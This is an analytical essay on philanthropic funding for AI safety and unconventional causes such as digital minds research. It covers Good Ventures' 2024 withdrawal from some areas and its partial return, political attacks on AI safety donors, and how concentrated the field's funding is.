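Small grants do badly on this test because the possible loss stays the same while the possible gain shrinks. This is a problem for unconventional causes, which usually start with small grants like the one for the Montreal project on AI consciousness. The problem is probably smaller than it appears in the table, since a reporter is less likely to notice a small grant. An exploratory grant can also be worth far more than the research it pays for if the funder learns from it whether a larger programme would be worthwhile.

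The test also leaves out the support that unusual work can attract. Habryka argued that research on neglected and peculiar questions had helped interest other donors, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Moskovitz doubted that these donors' interest had depended on such grants, and thought a different approach might have attracted a larger coalition. If Habryka is right, a funder should subtract the expected value of new support from the expected loss, which would in some cases favour the more unusual grant.

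A donor with a small share of the field may not see most of the loss. For example, several donors might share the $400 million programme, with one of them accounting for 5 percent of it, or $20 million. This donor is considering a $2 million grant that is twice as good as its marginal grant but has a 10 percent chance of causing a scandal that would cost every donor 10 percent of their programme's value. The donor expects to gain $2 million and lose $200,000, so the grant looks excellent. The other donors' expected loss is $3.8 million. Together, the donors would be $2 million better off on average without the grant.

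The small donor can make this mistake without being selfish. It may know its own programme better than everyone else's, or be more optimistic than others about the risk, a situation known as the unilateralist's curse. A donor that provides most of a field's money, by contrast, bears most of the loss itself, so its caution can protect smaller donors and grantees as well as its own reputation. But it can be too cautious if it overestimates *p*, and grantees then have few other sources of funding.

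### What experiments have found

Good evidence on *p* and *f* would settle much of this disagreement, but researchers haven't measured either for unconventional causes. They have tested the related ideas that talk of one AI risk distracts people from others and that radical groups change how people see their moderate allies.

Many critics of AI safety argue that speculation about human extinction draws attention away from present harms such as biased software and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of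 causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The experiments showed no consistent sign that these readers cared less about present harms. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

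These results count against the idea that public concern about AI is fixed, so one risk can gain attention only if another loses it. They are weaker evidence on whether a cause's reputation suffers. The researchers measured opinions right after people read a few headlines. They didn't ask what participants thought of the organisations raising the alarm or their donors, and they didn't measure where money went. The headlines also covered existential risk, which was already familiar from the news by 2024. A headline about the rights of software might have produced a different reaction.

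Research on social movements comes closer to testing spillover. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group that wanted either to improve conditions on farms or to end all human use of animal products. The group's tactics also varied. Some participants read about peaceful marches and teach-ins, while others read that activists had blocked traffic, thrown animal blood over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The second experiment used a similar design with climate groups.

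Radical tactics by the first group increased support for the moderate group. Average support for the moderates was 5.25 among people who read about radical tactics and 5.01 among those who read about peaceful ones. In the climate experiment, which used a longer scale, the averages were 73.15 and 69.31. Both differences are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. The radicals seem to have made the moderates look more reasonable by comparison, but people supported the first group less when its tactics or agenda were radical.

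For unconventional AI causes, the result for agendas matters more than the one for tactics, because philosophers who study digital minds ask unusual questions but use ordinary methods, such as writing papers and holding workshops. In both experiments, a radical agenda had no significant effect on support for the moderate group. If that carried over to AI, a digital minds institute would do little to help or harm a more conventional AI safety group, though people might still think less of the institute itself.

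This finding may not carry over to AI safety groups. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which Simpson and colleagues thought might have encouraged comparisons that favoured the moderates. Over a longer period, people might remember only a vague impression of the whole movement. The two groups also had different names and no stated connection, such as funding from the same billionaire, so the experiments can't show whether knowing of one would have changed participants' minds. And the participants were members of the public, while AI safety groups are often most concerned about the opinions of officials, journalists and other donors.

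Simpson and colleagues also warned that the effect could shrink or reverse if a movement's opponents persuaded people that its radical and moderate wings were one group. Opponents of AI regulation have been trying something similar.

### Political pressure in 2025 and 2026

In late 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organisations had tried to influence American AI policy without registering as foreign agents. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit that had co-hosted a conference in San Francisco and lobbied federal lawmakers. Cruz later demanded answers from the Future of Privacy Forum about its use of federal grants to promote state AI laws, the committee announced. The Forum works on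 technology policy broadly, so groups outside AI safety have faced similar pressure.

NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits critical of it as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk. The non-profits considered the subpoenas too broad and thought OpenAI was trying to intimidate them. One recipient was Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring and worked on SB 53, a California bill requiring more transparency from large AI companies. thezvi's *OpenAI #15* quotes Calvin's complaint that OpenAI demanded all his private communications about the bill. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and had nothing to do with the bill.

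OpenAI gave a different explanation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI executive Jason Kwon said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case, and that OpenAI wanted to find out about possible conflicts of interest or links to competitors. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Asking about Musk's money is reasonable in a lawsuit against Musk, but it is harder to see why the case required one employee's messages about a state bill. Whatever OpenAI intended, responding to a subpoena takes time and lawyers, which strains a small non-profit more than a large company. OpenAI also asked Encode about its funders, so even donors who give quietly to such a group may be drawn into a dispute.

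White House officials criticised the movement as a whole. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a senior adviser on AI policy, attacked what he called an "AI safety industrial complex". He also argued that the effective altruism and AI safety lobby had traditionally been allied with the left. The next month David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, describes how Sacks drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk from AI to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Weiss-Blatt identified Open Philanthropy as by far the largest funder.

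In that list, reputational damage spreads between donors as well as between donors and grantees. Moskovitz had no part in Bankman-Fried's crimes, but naming them together as backers of one plot turns Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction into an argument against AI safety. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that Weiss-Blatt's map covered hundreds of separate organisations, which used similar language but did not necessarily coordinate.

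Sacks's claim about public opinion is also doubtful. He cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't show what donors' money achieved. If the donors had manufactured American distrust, people would probably worry most about extinction. But Hoes and Gilardi found that participants worried more about immediate harms.

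The accusations returned in September 2026. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that leading voices in the Trump administration had begun to target effective altruism. On the same day Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, reported critics' claims that Moskovitz's network was fuelling a coordinated campaign of "doomerism" to shape AI policy. Mizell also called Moskovitz a Democratic "megadonor". His party donations have become part of the argument about his AI grants, although the donations and the grants support different things. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that some critics of the administration saw the attacks as a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI.

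Other official actions in 2026 targeted foreign influence rather than AI safety. The Office of Sen. Cotton published a letter asking the Justice Department to investigate foreign efforts to stop data centre construction. The Washington Times (2026) described reports of similar campaigns, many from China. In July six members of the House asked for an investigation of foreign-linked groups that try to influence AI policy. Their letter (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026) names no AI safety organisation, but in it they ask whether groups that lobby on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents. Some AI safety groups work on export controls, so an investigation could eventually reach them.

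Donors also had a more general reason to worry. In September 2026 a group of senators wrote to the Treasury about a newspaper report that officials were planning to revoke the tax-exempt status of left-leaning organisations, including the Open Society Foundations. The senators pointed out that federal law forbids senior officials to request an audit of a particular taxpayer (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Although the organisations they listed do not work on AI safety, a donor whom the administration's allies already describe as a Democratic backer could reasonably expect to be a target too.

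AI policy work currently seems to pose a greater political risk to donors than research on digital minds. Sacks complained about groups that want to regulate or halt advanced AI, and OpenAI's subpoenas went to organisations that had challenged the company. Similarly, one observer noted in 2024 that most negative coverage of effective altruism in the previous year had concerned areas that Good Ventures was keeping, rather than those it was leaving. That doesn't prove the abandoned areas were safe, because they were small and few reporters had looked at them.

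A donor who is already under attack has to consider how much a new grant would add to the existing damage. Critics who have decided that a donor is funding a conspiracy may not think much worse of it for supporting a few philosophers. But a strange grant could give those critics an easy example to use against the donor's policy work. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the critics want to persuade undecided people, who are the most likely to change their view of AI safety after hearing that the same donor pays for research on whether software has feelings.

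## Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024 and partial return in 2025

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the largest donor in AI safety, decided to fund fewer kinds of work, and research on digital minds was among the subjects it declined to fund. Its co-founder Dustin Moskovitz then spent hours answering critics in public, which large donors rarely do. Good Ventures partly reversed the decision about fifteen months after making it.

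### The June 2024 statement

Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes", smaller lines of work within its focus areas. Together, these sub-causes made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area, and it would not close any whole programme. By default, it would also stop expanding into new causes in the near term. It had already told the grantees who would lose funding, and it apologised for any harm its exit caused them. It planned to give more in the remaining areas.

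Good Ventures said the problem was limited attention. It had been adding focus areas quickly to reach a "spend-down" rate of giving, which eventually uses up a fortune instead of preserving it. Each new cause took significant time and energy from its leaders, more than its earlier plans had allowed for. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, so those leaders are probably just Tuna and Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy could hire more people to investigate grants, but the couple would have no more time to understand them.

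According to the statement, Good Ventures made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff. Berger added that his staff would now need a stronger case for any grant that might use up the donor's limited bandwidth, so the change also affected areas that Good Ventures wasn't leaving. One critic predicted that most of the staff, if surveyed, would expect a huge shift and say they could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" and called "huge" a judgement call.

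The percentages are shares of Good Ventures' budget. The effect on the fields it left could be much larger, because a small part of a donor's budget can be almost all of a field's funding. A critic later estimated that Good Ventures gave away about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. If so, the exits could have amounted to nearly $30 million a year, more than 60 times the two 2021 grants for research on AI consciousness combined. The 5 percent also leaves out any cause that Good Ventures had decided not to enter, such as digital minds.

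### Which areas lost support

Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it was leaving. Berger named only digital minds, and grantees and commenters identified most of the others. Habryka reported that the change also affected the rationality community, the network of people around LessWrong who try to improve their reasoning.

| Area | What changed | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
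| Digital minds | No new programme | Official: Berger, June 2024 |
| Some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy | Good Ventures thought it was the wrong funder | Official: an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, late 2024 |
| Macrostrategy and futurism | Narrower limits than after October 2025 | Official, but only by implication from the 2025 reopening |
| Farmed invertebrates, such as insects and shrimp | Exit | A grantee, Rethink Priorities |
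| Wild animals | Exit | A grantee, Rethink Priorities |
| Gene editing | Exit | One commenter |
| Lightcone Infrastructure and others in the rationality community | No further grants | A grantee, Habryka |

The evidence for the unofficial entries varies in strength. Rethink Priorities, a research group that studies animal welfare among other subjects, had received the money in question and was in a position to know. Moskovitz also used insect welfare as an example of work he had doubts about, which supports the group's account. The evidence on gene editing is much weaker, because the commenter who mentioned it gave no source and didn't know whether the exit covered uses in human health, such as fighting malaria.

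Several people asked for a full list. Small donors wanted to know where their money had become more useful, and one commenter pointed out that nobody could offer to replace funding for wild animals without knowing it was gone. Moskovitz declined to discuss specific decisions because he expected people to use further detail against him. He later explained that he meant attacks from effective altruists who wanted to debate where every boundary lay. His caution is understandable, but it made it harder for other donors to do what Good Ventures hoped they would.

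### Why Good Ventures left

Some readers didn't believe the explanation about time. One asked why research on digital minds should need so much more of the donor's time and attention than technical AI safety did, and why Good Ventures didn't admit that it had little faith in some of the work. Habryka also suspected that the explanation was a euphemism. He guessed that Tuna and Moskovitz didn't think the areas were valuable, and that they had strong opinions about anything that might harm their public reputation or that was "weird" in a way that might cause them other problems.

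Moskovitz replied that the guess about reputation and weirdness was basically right, although he thought the harm extended to the whole movement, not just the couple. He said he believed all the areas were valuable, at least in expectation. Many readers took this to confirm that Good Ventures had withdrawn to protect its image.

He then withdrew the reply, writing that every reader had misunderstood what he was affirming. He had taken the second half of Habryka's sentence to include downsides other than reputational ones, and had been pleased to see someone acknowledge them. Habryka answered that he had never meant only public relations. The two men may therefore have agreed on this point from the start, and the withdrawn reply is poor evidence that reputation drove the decision.

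Moskovitz called "PR risk" an unnecessarily narrow way to think about the exits. He listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as things he had less of than money. He said Good Ventures had reached a point where its capital felt almost infinite, and had wrongly assumed that everything else was too. He wanted AI safety to get more of these scarcer resources, at least for now.

Moskovitz gave two examples of non-financial burdens. The first was his anxiety about possible retribution for the couple's national political work, which he called a "stressful side hustle". He believed in that work and continued it, but the stress helps explain why he had less patience for everything else. The second, which few people would call a reputational concern, was insect welfare, where each dollar might otherwise have helped chickens, cows or pigs. He had thought about insects for a long time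 without being convinced, and wanted someone who felt strongly about them to take over.

Moskovitz also felt responsible for what his money funded. He was tired of discovering that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed, and he would presumably have minded even if no journalist ever found out. One participant suggested that he thought like a virtue ethicist, who cares about acting well and taking responsibility, rather than a utilitarian, who funds whatever has the highest expected value. Moskovitz answered that the difference between work he did and didn't endorse explained some of the decision, but not all of it.

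Another participant was puzzled that a donor who already delegated so much grantmaking couldn't also delegate these worries. Moskovitz replied, in effect, that he didn't trust anyone enough. He had first tried to weed out individual grants, but his impression of a grant when he made it poorly predicted the trouble it would cause later. He couldn't know every grantee, and he had disagreed with the results too often to defer to others, including Open Philanthropy. He therefore made broad cuts, concentrating on areas where he had little conviction and expected the most pain.

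That combination explains the pattern of exits better than strangeness or bad publicity does. Moskovitz received plenty of criticism for Good Ventures' AI policy work, but Good Ventures kept it because he believed in it. He also said Good Ventures would keep funding a lot of weird things. Digital minds are the hardest case to fit, because he thought they might deserve moral concern. But he was fully occupied with AI safety and thought a different funder could take on the arguments and publicity that came with the subject.

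Reputation was still part of the reason, as Moskovitz's worry about *Terminator* comparisons and his experience over Chesa Boudin suggest. When someone pointed out that most recent bad press concerned areas that Good Ventures was keeping, Moskovitz agreed that a lot of negative attention would continue. But he said he came from the "less is less" school of public relations, presumably meaning that fewer controversial grants are better even if critics still have plenty to write about. Habryka replied that there would also be a lot less positive attention.

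### The charge of a blacklist

Habryka thought that Good Ventures had described the policy misleadingly. If it had only reduced its number of priorities, he argued, it would have had no reason to drop Lightcone, which works on AI safety. Based on an email he had received and what he had heard from others, he called the policy a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions. On his account, a group could lose its funding because of who it associated with or what it had come to believe, while another group with the same aim kept its funding.

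His deeper objection was that AI risk is too complicated for a funder to decide in advance which conclusions researchers may reach. He argued that researchers who follow arguments wherever they lead will eventually reach embarrassing conclusions, and that funders should judge them by the consistency of their reasoning and the accuracy of their predictions. He also considered digital minds directly relevant to AI safety, because whether AI systems have interests could affect which strategies for controlling them are wise or acceptable.

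Moskovitz disagreed about the rationality community in particular. Its members try to judge each idea separately from a person's other opinions, a habit they call decoupling. He thought this had turned into a purity test, under which people with fringe views were welcome if they held at least one true and contrarian opinion. Moskovitz wrote that he couldn't control the norms effective altruists chose, only whether he fuelled them. Habryka replied that the community was very selective about whom it respected in the long run, and that a donor needn't belong to it to fund good work there.

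The word "blacklist" describes Good Ventures' exit from Lightcone better than its exits from work on insects and wild animals. Giving up a whole subject leaves a donor with less to understand. But Lightcone works in a field that Good Ventures was expanding, so dropping it saved attention mainly by sparing the donor arguments about the people involved. Moskovitz came close to accepting this when he said that broad cuts had been necessary because he couldn't separate himself from his grantees, in reputation or otherwise. Habryka welcomed the clarification but thought the original announcement should have been more open about it.

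Habryka also predicted that the cuts would drive away talented people and other donors. He thought the strangest work had attracted many of the most capable people to the field, and that some would lose interest if it disappeared. Moskovitz conceded, based on Habryka's account of how people felt, that his decisions were having an unintended chilling effect, and said he would try to reduce it. He also suggested that Habryka could learn from the episode that if the largest donor found these ideas and behaviour off-putting, others whom the community wanted to win over might too. Habryka agreed that he should take this seriously.

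Moskovitz and Habryka disagreed most sharply about how strange work affects other donors. Moskovitz had watched the movement become less and less appealing to funders, and believed this was connected to its expansion into areas he found hard to support. Habryka credited such work with attracting Tallinn, Buterin and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. The two views are compatible, since a strange cause might attract a few enthusiasts while repelling a larger number of more cautious donors, who are harder to identify.

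One participant thought it was healthy for donors to support only what they wholeheartedly believed in, and expected the best of the dropped projects to find funders who believed in them more, but worried that some great projects would suffer in the meantime. Another argued that a funder whose earlier grants had encouraged people to enter a field should leave it slowly, much as American law requires more notice for mass layoffs than for a single dismissal.

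### Where the dropped areas found money

Other funders only partly replaced Good Ventures' money for animal research. That money had supported much of Rethink Priorities' work on invertebrates and wild animals over the previous 18 months, including publications on shrimp and farmed insects. A few months after the exit, a Rethink Priorities staff member reported that The Navigation Fund had promised to sustain the insect work through 2026, but that the organization's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. Some donors were interested for the next year or two, but the long-term outlook had become much worse.

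The Navigation Fund, McCaleb's foundation, also helped pay for the first large open call on digital minds. So one of the donors Habryka had named as an admirer of strange causes did fund two of them after Good Ventures declined to. This is some evidence for Habryka's view that such causes can attract their own money. It doesn't show that they first drew McCaleb to the field, which Moskovitz had doubted.

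Open Philanthropy also found other donors to replace some of Good Ventures' funding. Late in 2024, one of its AI grantmakers wrote that over the previous year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to groups working on global catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. It was advising more than 20 other philanthropists on these risks. They turned down most of its recommendations, but enough of them said yes that the organisations it recommended often got funded.

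#### Right-of-centre AI policy

The dispute over conservative AI policy work lasted longer because people disagreed about the basic facts. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund policy work even slightly to the right of centre. The leader of another organisation replied, without elaborating, that this was false, and Habryka complained that a bare denial from someone in authority helped nobody.

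Other people looked for counterexamples. Open Philanthropy had funded immigration research at the Niskanen Center, which grew out of the libertarian movement, and, in 2021, a criminal justice programme at the American Conservative Union, which runs the conservative conference CPAC. Those grants show that it once worked with the right, but neither concerned AI policy, and the 2021 grant came well before the withdrawal. Someone also asked a language model to sort the 2024 grants by political leaning, but this settled little because the model seems to have counted animal advocacy and global health as left-wing.

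The Open Philanthropy grantmaker eventually confirmed part of the claim, saying that Good Ventures had indicated it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. The grantmaker added that the boundaries were fuzzy and much narrower than Habryka had suggested, and that Good Ventures also funded many people who worked with Republicans, such as the Horizon fellows.

The grantmaker denied that this had left conservative groups short of money, saying that other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for such work, and that years of searching had turned up only a few projects that looked good enough. A critic doubted this, arguing that Open Philanthropy rarely met the people who could do such work well, and that the largest donor's reluctance discouraged founders from trying. Given Karnofsky's earlier point about causes that lack ready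 projects, the shortage of projects is weak evidence that the restriction did no harm. But if the grantmaker was right about the money, the exit hurt conservative AI policy less than it hurt animal research.

#### Digital minds

Digital minds research recovered best. Rethink Priorities thought it had lost significant funding for digital sentience too, though its staff member called this estimate speculative. It had found only short-term replacements. But in 2025, Longview and its partners launched their open call. In *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, a fundraising post for its Emerging Challenges Fund, Longview reported that it had helped "catalyze" digital sentience as a field that year. It was also running a private Digital Sentience Fund for donors giving more than $100,000.

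Longview sends reports on its private funds directly to donors and doesn't publish them. This suits donors who think the subject is worthwhile but don't want to argue about it in public, and it may have brought in money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. But outsiders can't easily tell how much money the field receives, so a researcher deciding whether to leave a secure job to work on digital minds may underestimate the support available.

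### The return

On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was open to funding its recommendations on digital minds. Open Philanthropy had not yet decided where the work would fit or whether to hold a public call for applications. Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants and a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy and futurism, but only case by case. Open Philanthropy hoped to develop clearer rules later. It did not think the change was huge in practice, because it was already working more with other donors.

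The announcement gave no reason. By October 2025 other donors had started funding work on digital minds, so Good Ventures could join them without becoming the public face of the subject. That fits Moskovitz's earlier wish to share the work of defending a cause. He may also have had more time, or may have changed his mind about the research after AI companies started to take it seriously. Anthropic, for example, had announced its own programme on the welfare of AI models in April 2025.

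Conservative policy work had become more valuable because Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in November 2024, and a donor who wanted to influence federal AI policy now needed people Republicans would listen to. The election doesn't explain why Good Ventures also became open again to funding work on digital minds or macrostrategy.

Open Philanthropy did not mention farmed invertebrates, wild animals or the rationality community. Good Ventures therefore at least partly returned to the AI causes it had turned down, but announced no return to the animal causes. Since both kinds of work sound strange to outsiders, the difference suggests that strangeness mattered less to Moskovitz than his level of conviction and the growing importance he gave to AI.

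In July 2026, Moskovitz's most persistent critic, Habryka, introduced a platform through which several donors can fund the same projects (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). He expected Moskovitz to contribute about $5 million to the first round, and $10 million over the first year if that round went well. Lightcone, which had said that Good Ventures had blacklisted it, charges a fee of 3 percent, or less for large donors, so it would earn up to $150,000 from Moskovitz's first-round contribution.

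This was a limited reversal, because each donor on the platform controls their own money and Moskovitz could still avoid every area he had left in 2024. But he cannot stop other donors from funding projects he dislikes, and he would be sharing a platform with them. The organisers of Lightcone Commons complain on its website that funders often police their grantees' associations and reputations for good publicity. A donor mainly concerned with avoiding embarrassing connections would probably not have considered joining. When Habryka announced these sums, funders could still withdraw, so the sums were plans rather than commitments. By mid-November the platform had settled its first round of grants.

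### Whether a backlash came

The exits offer a rough test of the fear that digital minds research would provoke a backlash and damage AI safety. Other donors publicly funded the work in 2025 and 2026, and several prominent people and state legislators attacked the ideas behind it.

In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, published an essay arguing that companies should build AI for people and not to be a person. He predicted that developers would soon be able to make systems that seemed conscious, and that some users would then demand rights or citizenship for them. He considered research on AI welfare premature and dangerous because it could encourage users to think this way. His position gave companies that might have cooperated with such research reason to notice. But he was objecting to an idea and its effects on users, not campaigning against the research's funders.

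State legislators have also moved against legal rights for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to AI, animals and parts of the natural environment. Utah passed a similar law in 2024, before Good Ventures announced its withdrawal. Both laws were partly meant to stop campaigners from winning legal rights for rivers and other natural features. In 2025 an Ohio legislator proposed a bill that would declare AI systems non-sentient and prevent them from marrying or owning property.

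The timing of the Idaho and Utah laws makes it unlikely that grants for digital minds research provoked them. Some legislators would probably have opposed AI personhood even without philanthropic funding for the subject. The laws restrict what courts and governments may recognise but don't prevent research. They could still make the field's work harder, because a legislature that has declared AI non-sentient is unlikely to want new evidence on the question.

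Moskovitz had feared that digital minds would make AI safety look like science fiction, but Sacks and Krishnan made AI safety groups look extreme without relying on that subject. Good Ventures became open to the subject again about six weeks after Suleyman's essay appeared, so his criticism evidently didn't deter the funder.

This is a weak test, though. Good Ventures was absent during the first months of renewed funding, so critics had little opportunity to connect the research with Moskovitz, and nobody can tell what they would have written if he had been its main funder. The field was also still small, and some of its money came through a private fund. The lack of an obvious scandal might mean that the fear was exaggerated, or that caution worked. The evidence still slightly favours Habryka, because critics looking for ways to discredit AI safety after 2025 could have pointed to a public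 call for research on AI consciousness, but they mostly talked about other things.

### What the withdrawal cost

When a commenter complained that Good Ventures was taking money from animals to spend on AI, someone with knowledge of the plans replied that the farm animal welfare budget was not changing and that any money withdrawn from work on invertebrates would go to other work on farmed animals. The loss therefore depends on how much better the dropped work was than whatever replaced it.

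Suppose Good Ventures moved *g* dollars a year to other grants, and the work it dropped did *m* times as much good per dollar as those grants. The yearly loss is then (*m* − 1)*g*, measured in dollars of replacement grants. If *g* is at its upper limit of about $30 million, the loss is $15 million a year when *m* is 1.5 and $60 million when *m* is 3. If Moskovitz was right to doubt the dropped work and *m* was only 0.8, the change produced a gain of $6 million a year.

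Good Ventures also hoped to make better use of its leaders' attention. The other $570 million of its annual grants would have to do only 2.6 percent more good to make up for a loss of $15 million, or 10.5 percent more for a loss of $60 million. The smaller improvement sounds achievable for a couple who had felt overextended, but it is unclear whether it happened, because Open Philanthropy's staff did most of the work on those grants and had lost some of their freedom to choose them.

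The calculation also omits the causes that Good Ventures never entered. For digital minds, the main harm was probably delay. The first large open call came in 2025, about six to eighteen months after the withdrawal. Open Philanthropy might not have been any faster, because its staff had only been interested in exploring the subject and would have had to investigate it first, so there may have been little or no delay. But in a field of perhaps a few dozen people, even six months of uncertainty could lead some to take other jobs, and they may not return when funding becomes available.

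The Navigation Fund could have spent its replacement grant for insect research on something else, so another project may have gone without funding. If the withdrawal persuaded donors to give more in total, much of Good Ventures' departure was harmless or even useful. If donors only redirected money they would have given anyway, the funding gap moved to other projects, where it is harder to see.

The least visible losses are the projects that nobody proposed. A researcher who hears that the largest funder dislikes a subject may never apply, or may remove the odd part of a proposal, and grant databases record neither choice. Good Ventures can reverse a policy in one announcement, but people who remember the withdrawal may reasonably wonder how long its renewed interest will last, particularly in areas it still considers only case by case.

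## Dependence on one large donor

A donor's change of mind does the most damage when researchers have no other donor to ask. A researcher turned down by one of ten similar-sized funders can apply to the other nine, but if one funder provides most of a field's money, its refusal may end the project.

### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of the roughly $566 million in AI safety funding listed for 2025 in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), or 72 percent. For 2026, Manifund expects it to give $1 billion out of about $1.85 billion, or 54 percent. No official record of AI safety funding exists, and the bulletin is the best substitute. Manifund is a platform that makes small public grants and is one of the 13 funders listed.

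The largest funder's share doesn't show how the rest of the money is divided. Economists often measure the concentration of a market with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of everyone's shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Dividing 1 by *H* gives the effective number of funders, the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same index. If four funders each give a quarter of the money, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, so the effective number is four. Eight of the listed funders gave significant sums in 2025, but their effective number was only 1.8.

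| Year and assumption | Coefficient Giving's share | Herfindahl index | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, as listed | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 2026, as listed | 54% | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 2026, with only the Coefficient grants identified by November | 38% | 0.21 | 4.7 |

American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 0.18, and every row of the table is above that. But the 2026 figures are uncertain. The table lists $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, though by November the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics. In March Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because it wanted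 to spend some staff time creating organisations that could grow later. That warning now looks too cautious, since by November the grants in its public database and three large ones announced elsewhere came to about $527 million. This was already more than in the whole of 2025, though some of the money covers more than one year.

Many of the other figures are guesses. Longview's $200 million for 2026, for example, was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Some money is also counted twice, such as when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants. These errors could considerably change the effective number of funders, but probably not the conclusion that one grantmaker is much larger than any other.

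The table probably overstates the choice of funders for unconventional causes. Schmidt Sciences mainly funds academic research, and the Astralis Foundation concentrates on AI safety in Asia and Europe. Macroscopic, which helped pay for the 2025 call on digital minds, is the only funder on the list whose stated focus includes AI welfare, and it doesn't reply to most proposals. Longview's private fund for digital minds no longer has a working web page, and Longview had no open calls in November 2026. Although the field seems to have 13 funders, a digital minds researcher may have only two or three realistic options.

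### Whose money it is

Coefficient Giving recommends grants to several donors, so it accounts for a larger share of the field's funding than Good Ventures does. Other donors supplied about a fifth of the money it directed across all causes in 2025. If its AI grants had the same mix of donors, Good Ventures provided about $327 million of them, or 58 percent of the listed total for 2025. The true share could be higher or lower, because Coefficient Giving doesn't publish the mix for AI.

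In late 2024 Habryka estimated that Good Ventures accounted for at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Luke Muehlhauser, the grantmaker who had confirmed that Good Ventures was reluctant to fund some conservative policy work, replied that this was untrue, particularly for his AI governance and policy team. Habryka offered to bet that the figure for 2024 was above 90 percent, not counting grants that other donors would have made anyway.

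Coefficient Giving's total giving grew by over 50 percent in 2025 and the part from other donors more than doubled, which implies that other donors provided roughly 15 percent of its giving in 2024. Muehlhauser was therefore right about the simple totals. Habryka may still have been right about influence, but checking his claim would require knowing what each donor would have done without advice.

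Moskovitz also gives through other grantmakers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Jaan Tallinn started in 2019, recommended about $63 million in its main 2026 round. Tallinn is paying $34 million of that and Moskovitz $29 million. Some of the money that Manifund lists under SFF and Lightcone Commons is therefore his, and the field depends on him more than is apparent from its list of grantmakers. Having several grantmakers still helps applicants, because those Coefficient Giving turns down can seek the same donor's money from people with different tastes.

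In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Jack Lewars (2026) proposes a more practical test of dependence, namely whether another funder could take over as a grantee's main supporter if the current one left. He believes that organisations supported by Coefficient Giving often have no such funder. He acknowledges that he would benefit if donors looked for alternatives, because he advises major donors and manages a fund. But his test is a good one for small fields. Rethink Priorities' work on wild animals failed it in 2024, when no other donor offered secure long-term funding.

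### How one donor's preferences spread

A dominant donor can shape a field without telling anyone what to think. Lewars says he has been in strategy meetings where organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" These organisations have to guess the answer, so they may drop ideas the funder would have liked as well as those it would have refused.

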